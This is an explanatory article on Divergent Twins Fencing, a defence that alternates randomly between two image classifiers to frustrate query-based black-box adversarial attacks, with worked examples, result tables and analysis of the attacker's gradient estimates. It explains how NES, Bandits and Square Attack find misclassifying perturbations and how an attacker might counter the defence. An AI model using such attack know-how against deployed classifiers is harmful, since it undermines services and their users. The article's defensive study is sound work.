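# Twin-model defences against query-based black-box attacks on deep networks

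## How query attacks work and why a second model might slow them

A twin-model defence keeps two versions of an image classifier and uses one or the other to classify each incoming picture. It is meant to protect against an attacker who cannot see inside the classifier but can send it pictures and use the scores it returns to find a small change that would make it misclassify a picture.

The classifiers are deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels its example pictures correctly. The network receives each picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. It returns a score for every class, such as 0.60 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.10 spread over the other classes. The class with the highest score becomes the label.

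An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, though a person would still recognise it correctly. The idea is older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces it to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. It credits two groups with independently showing in 2013 how to produce such inputs systematically for models including neural networks.

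Researchers mostly use one of two norms to measure how slight a change to a picture is. The ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") norm is the largest change to any single number in the picture, so an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than a twentieth of the full range. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 bound lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) used an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and an ℓ2 bound of 5 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Spread evenly over a picture of 268,203 numbers, an ℓ2 bound of 5 allows a change of less than 0.01 to each number.

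Within the bound, the attacker tries to lower the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. For the cat above, the margin is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. Once the margin drops below zero, the label is wrong. A targeted attack seeks a particular wrong label, which is harder than getting any wrong label, so query counts for targeted and untargeted attacks are not directly comparable.

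### What the attacker can see

An attack is easiest when the attacker knows the model's weights. They can then calculate the gradient of the margin, which lists how fast the margin changes as each number in the picture increases. They move every number a little in the direction that lowers the margin, and repeat. NIST calls this the white-box setting and justifies studying it mainly as a worst-case test, since few outsiders ever have a company's weights.

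An attacker who doesn't know the target's weights can send it pictures, collect its answers and train a substitute model to imitate them. They then attack the substitute, whose weights they do know, and hope that the result also fools the target, which is called transfer. Transfer works, but unreliably. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, attribute its usually lower success rate to differences in architecture and training between the two models. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cite an attempt on Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, in which only 18% of the targeted examples transferred. However, the attacker only has to build the substitute once, so the work per picture falls as they alter more pictures.

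The remaining attacker only sends queries. They take one picture, submit altered copies of it, and adjust the alterations according to the answers. The twin defence in *Divergent Twins Fencing* (Farshadfar, Sadeghzadeh Mesgar and Jalili, 2025) addresses only this attacker, and the paper assumes they can send a limited number of queries and cannot fall back on a substitute model. That is a substantial restriction, because anyone who can query a classifier can in principle also save its answers and train a substitute on them.

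An attacker's query budget, the number of queries they can make, is limited by time, money and the risk of being noticed. Ilyas and colleagues reported in 2018 that Clarifai's detector for indecent images cost upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500 predictions, so an attack that took a million queries would cost about $2,400. A defence that multiplies the number of queries an attack needs may therefore be useful even if it cannot stop the attack.

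Query attacks also differ in what the model returns to the attacker. A score-based attack uses the class scores, while a decision-based attack sees only the label, which gives much less information because nearly every small change to a picture leaves the label unchanged. The same 2018 paper ran both kinds against one ImageNet classifier, with a randomly chosen target class each time. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of pictures with a median of 11,550 queries when it had full scores, and on 90% with a median of 2.7 million when it had only the top label. Without scores, the attacker sent many randomly jittered copies of each picture and used how often the target label appeared as a stand-in for its score, which explains much of the increase in queries.

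Both score-based and decision-based attacks have since become more efficient. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports that the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while decision-based ones need thousands. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that score-based attacks typically need fewer queries and succeed more often. Many customers need the scores, for example to decide when a person should check a result, so operators cannot simply withhold them. The twin defence aims to disrupt score-based attacks.

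### Measuring a slope with two queries

Write F(x) for the margin that the attacker computes from the scores for picture x. They cannot calculate its gradient, but they can measure a slope the way a walker in fog might, by taking a short step and checking whether the ground rose or fell. They choose a random direction u, which is a list of numbers as long as the picture, and a small probe size μ. They query x and x + μu, and form

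[F(x + μu) − F(x)] / μ × u.

The fraction is the slope along u. Multiplying it by u gives a direction in image space. This is the finite-difference estimate, which *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) describes as the common core of gradient-estimating attacks.

In a toy picture of two numbers, x = (0.50, 0.40), the margin is 0.30. The attacker sets μ = 0.01 and draws u = (1, −2), so the second query is (0.51, 0.38), where the margin is 0.32. The margin rose by 0.02, so the slope along u is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2 and the gradient estimate is 2 × (1, −2) = (2, −4). To lower the margin, the attacker steps against the estimate, and with a step size of 0.01 arrives at (0.48, 0.44). If the ℓ∞ bound is 0.03, then 0.44 is too far from the original 0.40, so the attacker trims it to 0.43.

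Suppose the true gradient was (4, 1), which fits the answers the attacker received. The estimate was poor, with the wrong sign for the second number, but the step still helped. Moving the first number down by 0.02 and the second up by 0.03 changes the margin by 4 × (−0.02) + 1 × 0.03 = −0.05, from 0.30 to 0.25.

For a small probe, the estimate is close to (u · ∇F) u, where ∇F is the true gradient and the dot stands for the dot product (multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results). The estimate's dot product with the true gradient is then close to (u · ∇F)², which cannot be negative. The attacker may learn almost nothing from one comparison, but a small enough step against the estimate will not take them the wrong way, apart from the effect of trimming at the bound. If u comes from a standard Gaussian distribution (independent bell-curve noise in every entry), the average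 of many such estimates approaches the gradient.

Attackers can succeed with a rough estimate of the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) calculate in *Prior Convictions* that measuring every pixel value separately would take 268,204 queries for a single gradient of Inception v3, a widely used ImageNet classifier. But when they gave a one-step attack the correct sign of the gradient for a random 20% of the pixel values in each picture and random signs for the rest, it still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the pictures.

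The probe size, μ, is a compromise. A smaller μ follows the local slope more closely but shrinks the difference between the two answers, so an error in either answer distorts the estimate more. A larger μ measures the slope over too long a distance to be much use. When Qin and colleagues raised μ from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, the failure rates of two standard attacks, NES and Bandits, rose from about 5% to 22.8% and 25.7% respectively. Attackers therefore have good reason to keep their probes short, even though short probes are the easiest to disrupt.

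### NES, Bandits and Square Attack

The natural evolution strategies (NES) attack by Ilyas and colleagues estimates the gradient by plain averaging. It draws random Gaussian directions u and compares the model's scores at x + μu and x − μu for each one, where x is the current picture and μ is the probe size. The paper used 50 queries per estimate and a probe size of 0.001. The attacker averages the results and keeps only the sign of each entry. They then move every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that helps the attack, clip the total change to the ℓ∞ bound and repeat. At 50 queries a step, a budget of 10,000 queries allows 200 steps.

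The same paper used a variant of the method to attack Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores, in unexplained units, for only some of its classes. The attack began with a photograph of a dog, which the service labelled correctly. It then alternated between blending in a picture of skiers and restoring the "dog" score whenever the blending lowered it. The final image looked like the skiers, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%.

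NES estimates each gradient as if nothing were known about it beforehand. *Prior Convictions* proved that NES comes very close to least squares, a classical estimation method that is optimal under that assumption. But an attacker does know that gradients at successive steps of an attack are similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient values, much as they tend to have similar colours, so an attacker can treat a square tile of pixels as a single unknown. Using tiles k pixels wide divides the number of unknowns by k².

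Bandits, the attack in that paper, uses both facts. It is named after bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only the loss from that action. The attacker keeps a running guess at the gradient instead of measuring a new one at each step. To correct the guess, they tilt it slightly towards a random direction and slightly away from it, then send the model a picture nudged along each version. They shift the guess towards the version that helped the attack more, then move the picture along the corrected guess. Each correction takes two queries. On Inception v3, with an ℓ∞ bound and 10,000 queries per picture, Ilyas and colleagues found that NES failed on 22.2% of pictures and Bandits on 4.6%. On the pictures where NES succeeded, it needed 1,735 queries on average, and Bandits needed 703.

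Square Attack uses no gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues start the ℓ∞ version by covering the picture with thin vertical stripes, shifting the colours in each up or down as far as the bound allows. The attacker then picks a square patch at random, sets each colour channel inside it to one extreme or the other, and queries the result. The attacker keeps the patch if the margin is lower than the best so far, and otherwise discards it and tries another. The squares shrink as the attack goes on. The shape matters because these networks scan a picture with small square filters, and for a given number of changed pixels, a square completely covers the most filter positions. In a test on ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, squares with one sign per colour channel needed 73 queries on average, against 401 for the same number of scattered pixels with random signs.

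Square Attack is simpler than Bandits but did far better. On Inception v3, it failed on 0.3% of pictures and averaged 197 queries over its successes, while Bandits failed on 3.4% and averaged 957. On VGG-16, Square Attack's median was a single query, so the opening stripes were enough for at least half the pictures. Because the attack never estimates a slope, a defence that only flattens or roughens the margin close to the picture does little against it.

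### The shared assumption and the twin idea

Square Attack still compares answers. NES subtracts one score from another, Bandits compares the results of two nudges, and Square Attack checks each new margin against a stored one that may be many queries old. These comparisons are informative only if both answers come from the same fixed function, so that the change in the picture alone explains the change in the score. Byun and colleagues note that query attacks implicitly assume each output corresponds exactly to the input the attacker sent. Both they and Qin and colleagues, in Random Noise Defence (RND), break this assumption by adding a little random noise to every input before classifying it.

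The twin defence breaks the assumption by changing the function between queries. The operator keeps an ordinarily trained classifier, the base model f, and trains a second, the twin model h, to be about as accurate but to give different scores near the same pictures. The system then picks one of the two at random to answer each query. In the toy example, suppose f answers the first query with a margin of 0.30, as before, but h answers the second with a margin of 0.27, where f would have given 0.32. The gap between the models is only 0.05, but the attacker divides it by a probe size of 0.01. The estimated slope is therefore −3 instead of 2, so the attacker steps the opposite way and f's margin rises to 0.39. The guarantee that came from the square no longer holds, because the two answers don't describe the same slope.

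An ordinary user sends a picture, reads the answer and moves on to a different picture. They never subtract one score from another, and since both models are accurate, adding the second should rarely give them a worse label. Farshadfar and colleagues base their case for usability on this. The argument is good for people who want labels, but weaker for anyone who relies on the scores or who submits the same picture twice and gets different scores.

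The defence began as a master's project at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, supervised by Rasool Jalili. Farshadfar (2023) already used the name Divergent Twins Fencing (DTF) in the resulting Farsi thesis, *Protecting Deep Neural Networks Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. Farshadfar, Sadeghzadeh Mesgar and Jalili presented the defence at the ISCISC'2024 conference in Tehran and published it in July 2025 in *ISeCure*, an information security journal. They tested it against the NES and Bandits attacks and compared it with RND, a rival defence.

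## Training a twin that answers differently

Farshadfar and colleagues built their twins on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The team had limited computing power, so it chose ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, for both twins.

The team first trained the base model f in the usual way, adjusting its weights in small steps over 100 epochs (passes through the training pictures) to lower a loss called cross-entropy. For one picture, cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and 0.10 gives a loss of 2.30. The trained model labelled 94.36% of the test pictures correctly, which the team considers about the best this design can do on this data.

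The twin h started as an exact copy of f. The team trained the copy for another 20 epochs, which took 30 to 40 minutes, on a different loss:

α × CrossEntropy(h(x), y) + β × CosineSimilarity(f(x + δε₁), h(x + δε₂)).

Here x is a training picture and y is its correct class. ε₁ and ε₂ are two separate draws of Gaussian noise, and δ sets the size of the noise. The cross-entropy term keeps h accurate on clean pictures. The similarity term compares f's list of scores for one noisy copy of the picture with h's list for another. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). Training lowers the total, which makes the two lists less similar. The weights α and β balance the terms. The team kept α at 1 and tried values of β from 0.1 to 1 and of δ from 0.0001 to 0.2.

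### One picture, worked through

A network produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose f's logits for a picture of a cat are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −2 for ship. The probabilities are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the cross-entropy is −ln 0.72, or about 0.33.

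At the start of training, h gives almost the same logits as f, so their cosine similarity is about 1. With β = 0.1, the loss is about 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43. Suppose training changes h's logits to (2, −2, 1), which makes ship the second most likely class instead of dog. The dot product of f's and h's logits is then 2 × 2 + 1 × (−2) + (−2) × 1 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the loss falls to 0.33. The probability of cat, the correct class, is still 0.72.

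This example assumes that the similarity term compares logits. Farshadfar and colleagues say only "outputs", but they probably mean logits, because they report that the similarity can reach −1. The cosine of two probability lists cannot fall below 0, since probabilities are never negative. It also usually stays close to 1. If both models give the correct class a probability of at least 0.9, the cosine is at least 0.98, however they distribute the rest.

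The noise has little effect at δ = 0.0001, the setting the team later picked as its best. A typical image file stores colours in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. With standard Gaussian noise, this δ typically moves each colour value by about a fortieth of one step, so the similarity term in effect compares the two models on the clean training pictures.

Separate noise draws help training get started. Cosine similarity is at its maximum when two lists point the same way, and a smooth function is flat at its maximum. If h were an exact copy of f and received the same input, the similarity term would therefore have zero gradient and give no direction for changing the weights. Slightly different inputs prevent this, as do the small random changes that ordinary training makes to h.

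### Why start from a copy?

Copying f saves most of the training time but is an unpromising way to get a different model. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) found that networks saved at different points of one training run gave similar predictions even when their weights had moved far apart, while networks trained from separate random starting weights gave quite different ones. A copy trained for 20 more epochs on cross-entropy alone would probably still give similar predictions to f, so most of the difference has to come from the similarity term.

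The argument for copying is accuracy, and the best evidence for it comes from an earlier project that used almost the same training method. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, considered a company that keeps a large model on its server and puts a smaller version on customers' phones. An attacker can extract the phone version, calculate its gradients and use them to attack the server model. To make those gradients less useful to the attacker, the researchers trained the phone version to minimise cross-entropy plus its cosine similarity to the server model. In some tests they measured similarity on the logits, as DTF appears to do.

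In one set of tests, h started as a trained ResNet-50 and was trained for 20 more epochs, a tenth of the original training. With a penalty on similar logits, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90% to 91%, against 91% without the penalty. When h was trained from scratch, the same penalty lowered accuracy by 7 to 12 percentage points. Starting from a good model seems to let h move away from f without first having to learn the task under a loss that hinders that learning.

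### Both models must still be right

The two terms of the DTF loss conflict because both models have to rank the correct class first. If f's logit for cat is large and positive, a large positive logit for cat in h adds to the dot product and raises the similarity. At a similarity of exactly −1, h's logits are f's multiplied by a negative number, so h ranks f's top class last and at least one of the models must misclassify the picture.

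Two models have more room to differ on the wrong classes, as the swap of dog and ship showed. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) train models to differ only in the probabilities they give to those classes. They argue that modern networks are already accurate on their training data, so forcing them to differ on the correct class loses more in accuracy than it gains. For two models, their measure of diversity is 1 − c², where c is the cosine between the two lists of wrong-class probabilities. In the cat example after the swap, the full probability lists have a cosine of 0.89, but the lists without cat have a cosine of only 0.10, which gives a diversity of 0.99 out of a possible 1.

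DTF's similarity term includes the correct class, so some loss of accuracy is to be expected. These are some of the results that Farshadfar and colleagues report for h:

| β | δ | Accuracy of h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no similarity term) | – | 94.30% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 93.87% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 94.05% |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 93.48% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 92.24% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 91.49% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 93.93% |

With δ at 0.05, h's accuracy falls steadily as β rises. At β = 1, h gets 851 of the 10,000 test images wrong, about 50% more than the 564 that f gets wrong. The team ruled out settings that lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point. With its preferred setting, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, h makes only 49 more errors than f. Customers see about half of those extra errors, because f answers some of their queries. If each model answers half of the queries, average accuracy is 94.1%, compared with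 94.36% for f alone.

The last row of the table is hard to explain. It has the largest β, but h is more accurate there than at any setting the team reports with β = 0.2. Changing δ from 0.05 to 0.01 made little difference at the smaller values of β, so a 2.4-point gain from the same change at β = 1 is surprising. The team says that β and δ interact and that no simple trend links them to the results. An error in the reported settings would also explain the row.

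Farshadfar and colleagues attribute the tight trade-off partly to ResNet-18's limited capacity and expect larger models to do better, but there is some evidence against this. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained nearly 600 groups of networks with extra loss terms that pushed the members' predictions apart or together, then averaged each group's predictions. Pushing them apart helped groups of very small networks, such as ResNet-8, but consistently hurt groups of larger ones, including ResNet-18. The researchers' explanation is that large networks are already confident and correct on most pictures, and the extra term damages those predictions most. DTF never averages its models' answers, so it doesn't need the group to beat its members, but it does need each member to stay accurate, and the members' accuracy suffered in these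 tests.

### What the similarity plots show

To check that the loss worked as intended, Farshadfar and colleagues plotted the cosine similarity between the outputs of f and h on the CIFAR-10 test images. For comparison, they separately trained another ordinary model, f′, for 100 epochs and plotted the similarity between its outputs and those of f. The outputs of f and f′ had similarities close to 1 for a wide range of images.

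The twin with β = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001 stayed closest to that baseline. The twins with β = 0.5 and β = 1, both with δ = 0.05, departed further, and the team describes similarities approaching 0 and, in extreme cases, reaching −1. The similarity term therefore changes the outputs, and a larger β changes them more. The plots use clean images, however, so they do not directly show how the models differ on the altered copies an attacker would send.

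The plots also fit poorly with the idea behind the defence, because the team's preferred setting produces the outputs most like those of two ordinary models. They chose it largely because it preserves accuracy, but the similarity raises the question of how much the special loss adds to simply training a second network. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, made a similar comparison with language models. Groups trained to give different outputs did no better on unfamiliar text than groups that differed only in their random starting weights. Yunis measured prediction quality and did not directly test attacks, but the result is a reason to treat an independently trained twin as a serious alternative to h.

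### Variants that the team proposed

Farshadfar and colleagues tested a variant of this training. They took four successive random steps from each training picture, instead of adding noise once, and applied the similarity term at every step, so that h would differ from f along a path like the one an attacker might follow. The noisy pictures need no labels, because only the clean one enters the cross-entropy term. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ten epochs of this training gave h an accuracy of 93.36%, compared with 94.05% for the single-step version, and improved the defence only slightly.

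They also suggest varying δ during training. They conjecture that small values protect better against attacks that start at the original picture and make tiny changes, and large values against attacks that start far away and work back towards it. Where computing power allows, they would add noise along every pixel value separately as well as in random directions, which would mean 3,072 directions for each CIFAR-10 picture and far more for larger photographs.

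Another proposal is to train f and h together by adding a cross-entropy term for f to the loss. Training could then adjust both models to make their answers differ, whereas at present it adjusts only h. But f, which is currently an ordinary model at full accuracy, might then lose accuracy too.

Joint training has worked poorly in a related setting. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) examined groups of networks trained to minimise the loss of their averaged prediction. That loss equals the networks' average loss minus a measure of their diversity, so training can lower it by inflating the diversity. The networks did this by shifting their outputs in opposite directions, which cancelled in the average. In tests on four tables of numerical data, subtracting each network's constant shift typically removed around half of the apparent diversity. On CIFAR-10,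 CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the jointly trained groups were less accurate than independently trained ones.

A loss with a similar structure has worked elsewhere. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) trained a model that decodes speech from brain recordings on the average of its logits over several recordings. The joint DTF loss also has a safeguard that the failed groups lacked, because f and h would each have their own cross-entropy term, so neither model's errors could be offset by the other's output.

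The team would also like to add a third model, g, which would train against f and h in alternation. They expect diminishing returns, with smaller differences between the models and lower accuracy for each one added. There is a geometric reason to expect the smaller differences. Two lists of scores can point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, but among k lists the average cosine between pairs cannot be lower than −1/(k − 1), which is −1/2 for three lists. Any two models will therefore tend to be more alike as more are added, though the larger set might still confuse an attacker more.

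Storing a second model doubles the memory needed for weights. To reduce that, the team proposes letting f and h share all but a few of their layers. The team also suggests adding images from outside CIFAR-10 to h's training data. Neither idea has been tried on DTF, and sharing layers would presumably leave h less room to differ from f.

### Different scores, but different slopes?

The cosine between two lists of logits is only loosely related to the margin that an attacker is trying to lower. Suppose again that f's logits for the cat picture are (2, 1, −2), and consider four possible twins:

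| h's logits (cat, dog, ship) | Change from f | Cosine with f | Probability of cat | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −2) | None | 1 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| (2, −2, 1) | Dog and ship swapped | 0 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| (−8, −9, −12) | 10 subtracted from each | −0.02 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| (4, 2, −4) | Each doubled | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

Subtracting 10 from every logit lowers the cosine slightly more than the swap does, but softmax cancels the change. If h did this for every picture, it would return the same probabilities as f, and alternating between the two would give no protection. Cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities, so it does not prevent such a shift. Doubling the logits, by contrast, leaves the cosine at 1 but changes the margin by 0.30, which could badly mislead an attacker who compares answers from the two models.

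If DTF does compare logits, part of the drop in its similarity plots could come from harmless uniform shifts. These shifts can't explain the whole drop, because they don't affect accuracy and the real twins lost some. Subtracting each list's average before calculating the cosine would remove the effect of the shifts.

The DTF loss also has no term for the slopes of the models' scores, known as input gradients. It compares only the scores that f and h give at or near a training picture. Suppose that f's margin is 0.30 + 2t after a step of length t in some direction. A twin with a margin of 0.27 + 2t differs from f in value everywhere but has the same slope. A twin with a margin of 0.30 − 2t agrees with f at the original picture but slopes the opposite way. A difference in value alone can spoil an attacker's estimate, as the toy example of the two queries showed, but it leaves both models vulnerable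 to the same changes.

Training for different scores may well also produce different slopes. After the swap in the cat example, f's margin is the gap between cat and dog, while h's is the gap between cat and ship. The changes that make a cat look more like a dog are probably not the ones that make it look more like a ship. But the loss doesn't guarantee this. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017), which trains one network to imitate another function, uses separate loss terms for the function's values and derivatives. Other methods, such as the one in *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020), penalise similar gradients directly.

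Hong and colleagues compared the two approaches on ResNet-50. Their attacker used the altered copy's gradients to guide its queries to the original model, with up to 4,000 queries per picture. Without a penalty, the attack succeeded on 99% to 100% of pictures. Penalising similar logits cut that to 80% at best. Penalising similar input gradients cut it to 15%, while the copy's accuracy stayed at 91%. Making the gradient penalty ten times as strong reduced accuracy to 72% and removed nearly all of the protection, so this penalty needs careful tuning too.

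These percentages do not apply to DTF, because an attacker there has no copy of either model to use as a guide. They do show that a network can learn to give quite different scores while its gradients remain similar enough to help an attacker. Hong and colleagues also found that the similarity of two models' input gradients predicted attack success better than the similarity of their logits did. Measuring gradient similarity for f and h would take only the two trained models and a set of test images.

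## What alternating between the twins does to the attacker's estimates

An attacker probing a DTF system computes each slope from two answers, and either model may have given either answer. Farshadfar and colleagues write out one possible combination, in which f answers the query for the original picture and h the query for the altered one. The measured slope then mixes the difference in the models' slopes with the difference in their scores, which affect an attack quite differently.

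Javeri and colleagues analyse a system that randomly picks one of two functions to answer each query, using the first with probability p and the second otherwise. They wrote the analysis to support a defence that alters the scores of a single model, but the algebra also applies to a pair of twin models.

### Four kinds of comparison

Write f(x) and h(x) for the two models' margins on picture x. Let λ₁ be 1 if f answers the query for the altered picture x + μu, and 0 if h answers it. Let λ₂ record the same for the original picture. The slope that the attacker measures along u is then

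λ₁ × [f(x + μu) − f(x)] / μ + (1 − λ₁) × [h(x + μu) − h(x)] / μ + (λ₁ − λ₂) × [f(x) − h(x)] / μ.

The first two terms give the slope of whichever model answered the query on the altered picture. The third term is the gap between the two models' margins on the original picture, divided by the probe size. It is zero when the same model answers both queries.

Suppose f gives a picture a margin of 0.80 and h gives it 0.74. Both margins fall along u with a slope of −0.5, so after a probe of size 0.01 they are 0.795 and 0.735. If each model answers half of the queries, the attacker gets one of these results:

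| Model for the altered picture | Model for the original | Chance | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | f | 1/4 | −0.5 |
| h | h | 1/4 | −0.5 |
| f | h | 1/4 | 5.5 |
| h | f | 1/4 | −6.5 |

The average of the four is −0.5, which is correct. But half of the comparisons are off by 6, twelve times the slope the attacker wants to measure.

The gap always drops out of the average, because λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1 with the same probability. Javeri and colleagues multiply the measured slope by u, as the attacker does, and average over random directions too. The mean estimate is

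p∇f + (1 − p)∇h,

where both gradients belong to slightly smoothed versions of the margins. (Smoothing replaces the margin at x with its average over Gaussian steps of size μ around x, which changes little when μ is small.) If the twins differ in value, the attacker's estimates become noisy but stay right on average. If the twins differ in slope, the average itself moves away from f's gradient, and no number of queries will move it back.

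### Noise from different scores

The gap term has a standard deviation of

√(2p(1 − p)) × |f(x) − h(x)| / μ.

In the example, the noise is 0.71 × 6, or about 4.2, while the slope is 0.5. Averaging n independent pairs of queries divides the noise by √n, so the attacker needs about 72 pairs, or 144 queries, to reduce it to the size of the slope. Even then, the average has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. Park, Khan and colleagues (2021) note in *Output Randomization* that when a defence adds random noise to a model's scores, averaging likewise reduces the variance only in proportion to the number of repeats.

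NES spreads its queries over many random directions, so an attacker doesn't need to measure any one of them 72 times. This sampling already makes the gradient estimates rough, and the gap between the twins makes them rougher. If 0.5 is a typical slope, the squared noise is 72 times the squared slope, and the attacker needs about 73 times as many directions to estimate the gradient equally well. That would make an attack limited to 1,000 queries impractical. This estimate also assumes a gap of 0.06, and the gap will be much smaller on pictures that both models classify with near certainty.

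The noise grows as the probe size μ shrinks, because NES probes in both directions and the attacker divides the gap between the twins by 2μ. At μ = 0.001, the size Ilyas and colleagues used, a gap of 0.06 gives noise with a standard deviation of about 21, and the attacker would need 1,800 pairs instead of 72.

An attacker can counter this by lengthening the probe. In the original example, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 cuts the noise to 0.85, and three pairs are enough to bring it down to the size of the slope. NES failed more often when Qin and colleagues made the same change, but an attacker would probably accept that to avoid most of a 72-fold increase in queries.

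Qin and colleagues analysed RND in a similar way, with ν as the size of the defender's noise. Their upper bound on the number of queries grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)², so a defender whose noise is as large as the attacker's probe raises the bound almost sixfold. In their experiments, however, NES still succeeded almost every time when ν and μ were both 0.01. They concluded that the defender's noise has to be larger than the probe.

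Noise in the picture affects the margin only through the slope, so RND has little effect on the answers where the margin is nearly flat. A gap between twins doesn't depend on the slope in this way, so even a gap of 0.01 would make the attacker's estimates very noisy in a flat region.

The noise also depends on p. It is greatest at p = 1/2 and disappears when one model answers every query. If f answered 90% of queries, the number of pairs in the example would fall from 72 to 26.

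### The draw has to change within a pair

All of this requires the operator to choose a model separately for each query. In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) studied the more favourable case for the attacker, where the searcher is minimising a function whose value depends on a random draw and can evaluate two points under the same draw. Anything the draw adds equally to both values cancels when the searcher subtracts them. The searcher can then place the two points as close together as they like. For convex (bowl-shaped) functions, they lose at most a factor of √d in convergence rate compared with using full gradients, where d is the number of inputs.

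An attacker on DTF would be in that position if the operator switched models only occasionally. Farshadfar and colleagues allow for this when they describe serving the two models "with varying probabilities over different time periods". If each model answered 100 queries in a row before the other took over, at most one in 50 pairs of consecutive queries would mix the models, and the attacker would get clean slopes from all the others. But they also describe sending different queries from the same user to different models, which fits better with choosing a model at random for each query.

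### Does the noise provably slow an attack?

Javeri and colleagues use the mean and the noise to derive a bound on gradient-estimating attacks, their Theorem 4.3. It concerns the average, over the T steps of an attack, of

p‖∇f‖² + (1 − p)(∇f · ∇h),

where ‖∇f‖ is the length of f's gradient. They prove that this average is at most

√( K/T × [p + (1 − p)r² + 2p(1 − p)(ε/ε′)²] ).

K depends on the picture size, the allowed perturbation, the steepness of f and the precision ε′. The ratio r compares the greatest steepness of h with that of f, and ε is the largest gap between their margins anywhere. ε′ is the most that smoothing may change f's margin, and it limits the probe size. The last term in the square brackets therefore represents the gap noise. With p = 1/2, equal steepness and a gap six times ε′, the brackets contain 19, compared with 1 for f alone, so the attacker would need 19 times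 as many steps to reach the same bound.

The bound also depends on the dot product ∇f · ∇h, which is negative when the gradients point in opposing directions. In that case, f's gradient can stay large without violating the bound. Javeri and colleagues conclude that the attacker has to take more steps when the gradients are misaligned.

That conclusion is stronger than what the theorem proves. The theorem gives an upper bound on how badly an attack can do, and a higher bound does not prove that any attack does worse. In the theorem, an attack succeeds when f's gradient becomes small, but a real attacker needs a wrong label. A very confident classifier can have a tiny gradient at the original picture, so an attack can meet the theorem's criterion before it has changed anything.

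Proving that noise slows every attack requires a lower bound on the attacker's error. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) proves one for a simpler problem, in which a searcher sees only function values with independent noise of standard deviation σ. After T queries in d dimensions, the expected error of even the best method is at least a constant times √(dσ²/T). Ten times the noise therefore requires 100 times as many queries for the same guarantee. This supports the idea behind alternation but doesn't prove that DTF slows every attack. The result assumes a bowl-shaped function, which a classifier's margin is not, and the proof uses Gaussian noise, which is harder to filter out than a switch between two fixed values.

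### Wrong decisions in random search

Square Attack uses only the sign of each difference to decide whether to keep a change. Theorem 4.4 of Javeri and colleagues gives a lower bound on the probability that this sign differs from the sign of the change in f's margin. The bound depends on the angle θ between the gradients of f and h.

Suppose first that h answers both queries. A random direction raises one margin and lowers the other only if it falls in one of two wedges between the gradients' level lines, each θ wide. The chance of that is θ/180°, so it is 0 if the gradients agree and 1/2 if they are at right angles. Since h answers both queries with probability (1 − p)², the probability of a wrong decision is at least

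(1 − p)² × [θ/180° − c],

where c allows for the curvature of the two margins and grows with the probe size and the number of inputs.

This guarantee is weak in practice. A model's relative curvature is how fast its gradient can change per unit of distance, as a fraction of the gradient's length. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a probe size of 0.01, c is about 12 times the combined relative curvature of the two models. If the gradients are at right angles, the brackets are positive only when that combined curvature is below about 0.04. Otherwise the theorem does not guarantee any errors in the attacker's estimates.

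The proof also leaves out every comparison that mixes the two models. This makes sense for the defence Javeri and colleagues propose, which ends up using the second function for every query. But when a defence alternates between twins, the mixed comparisons cause most of the error in the attacker's estimates.

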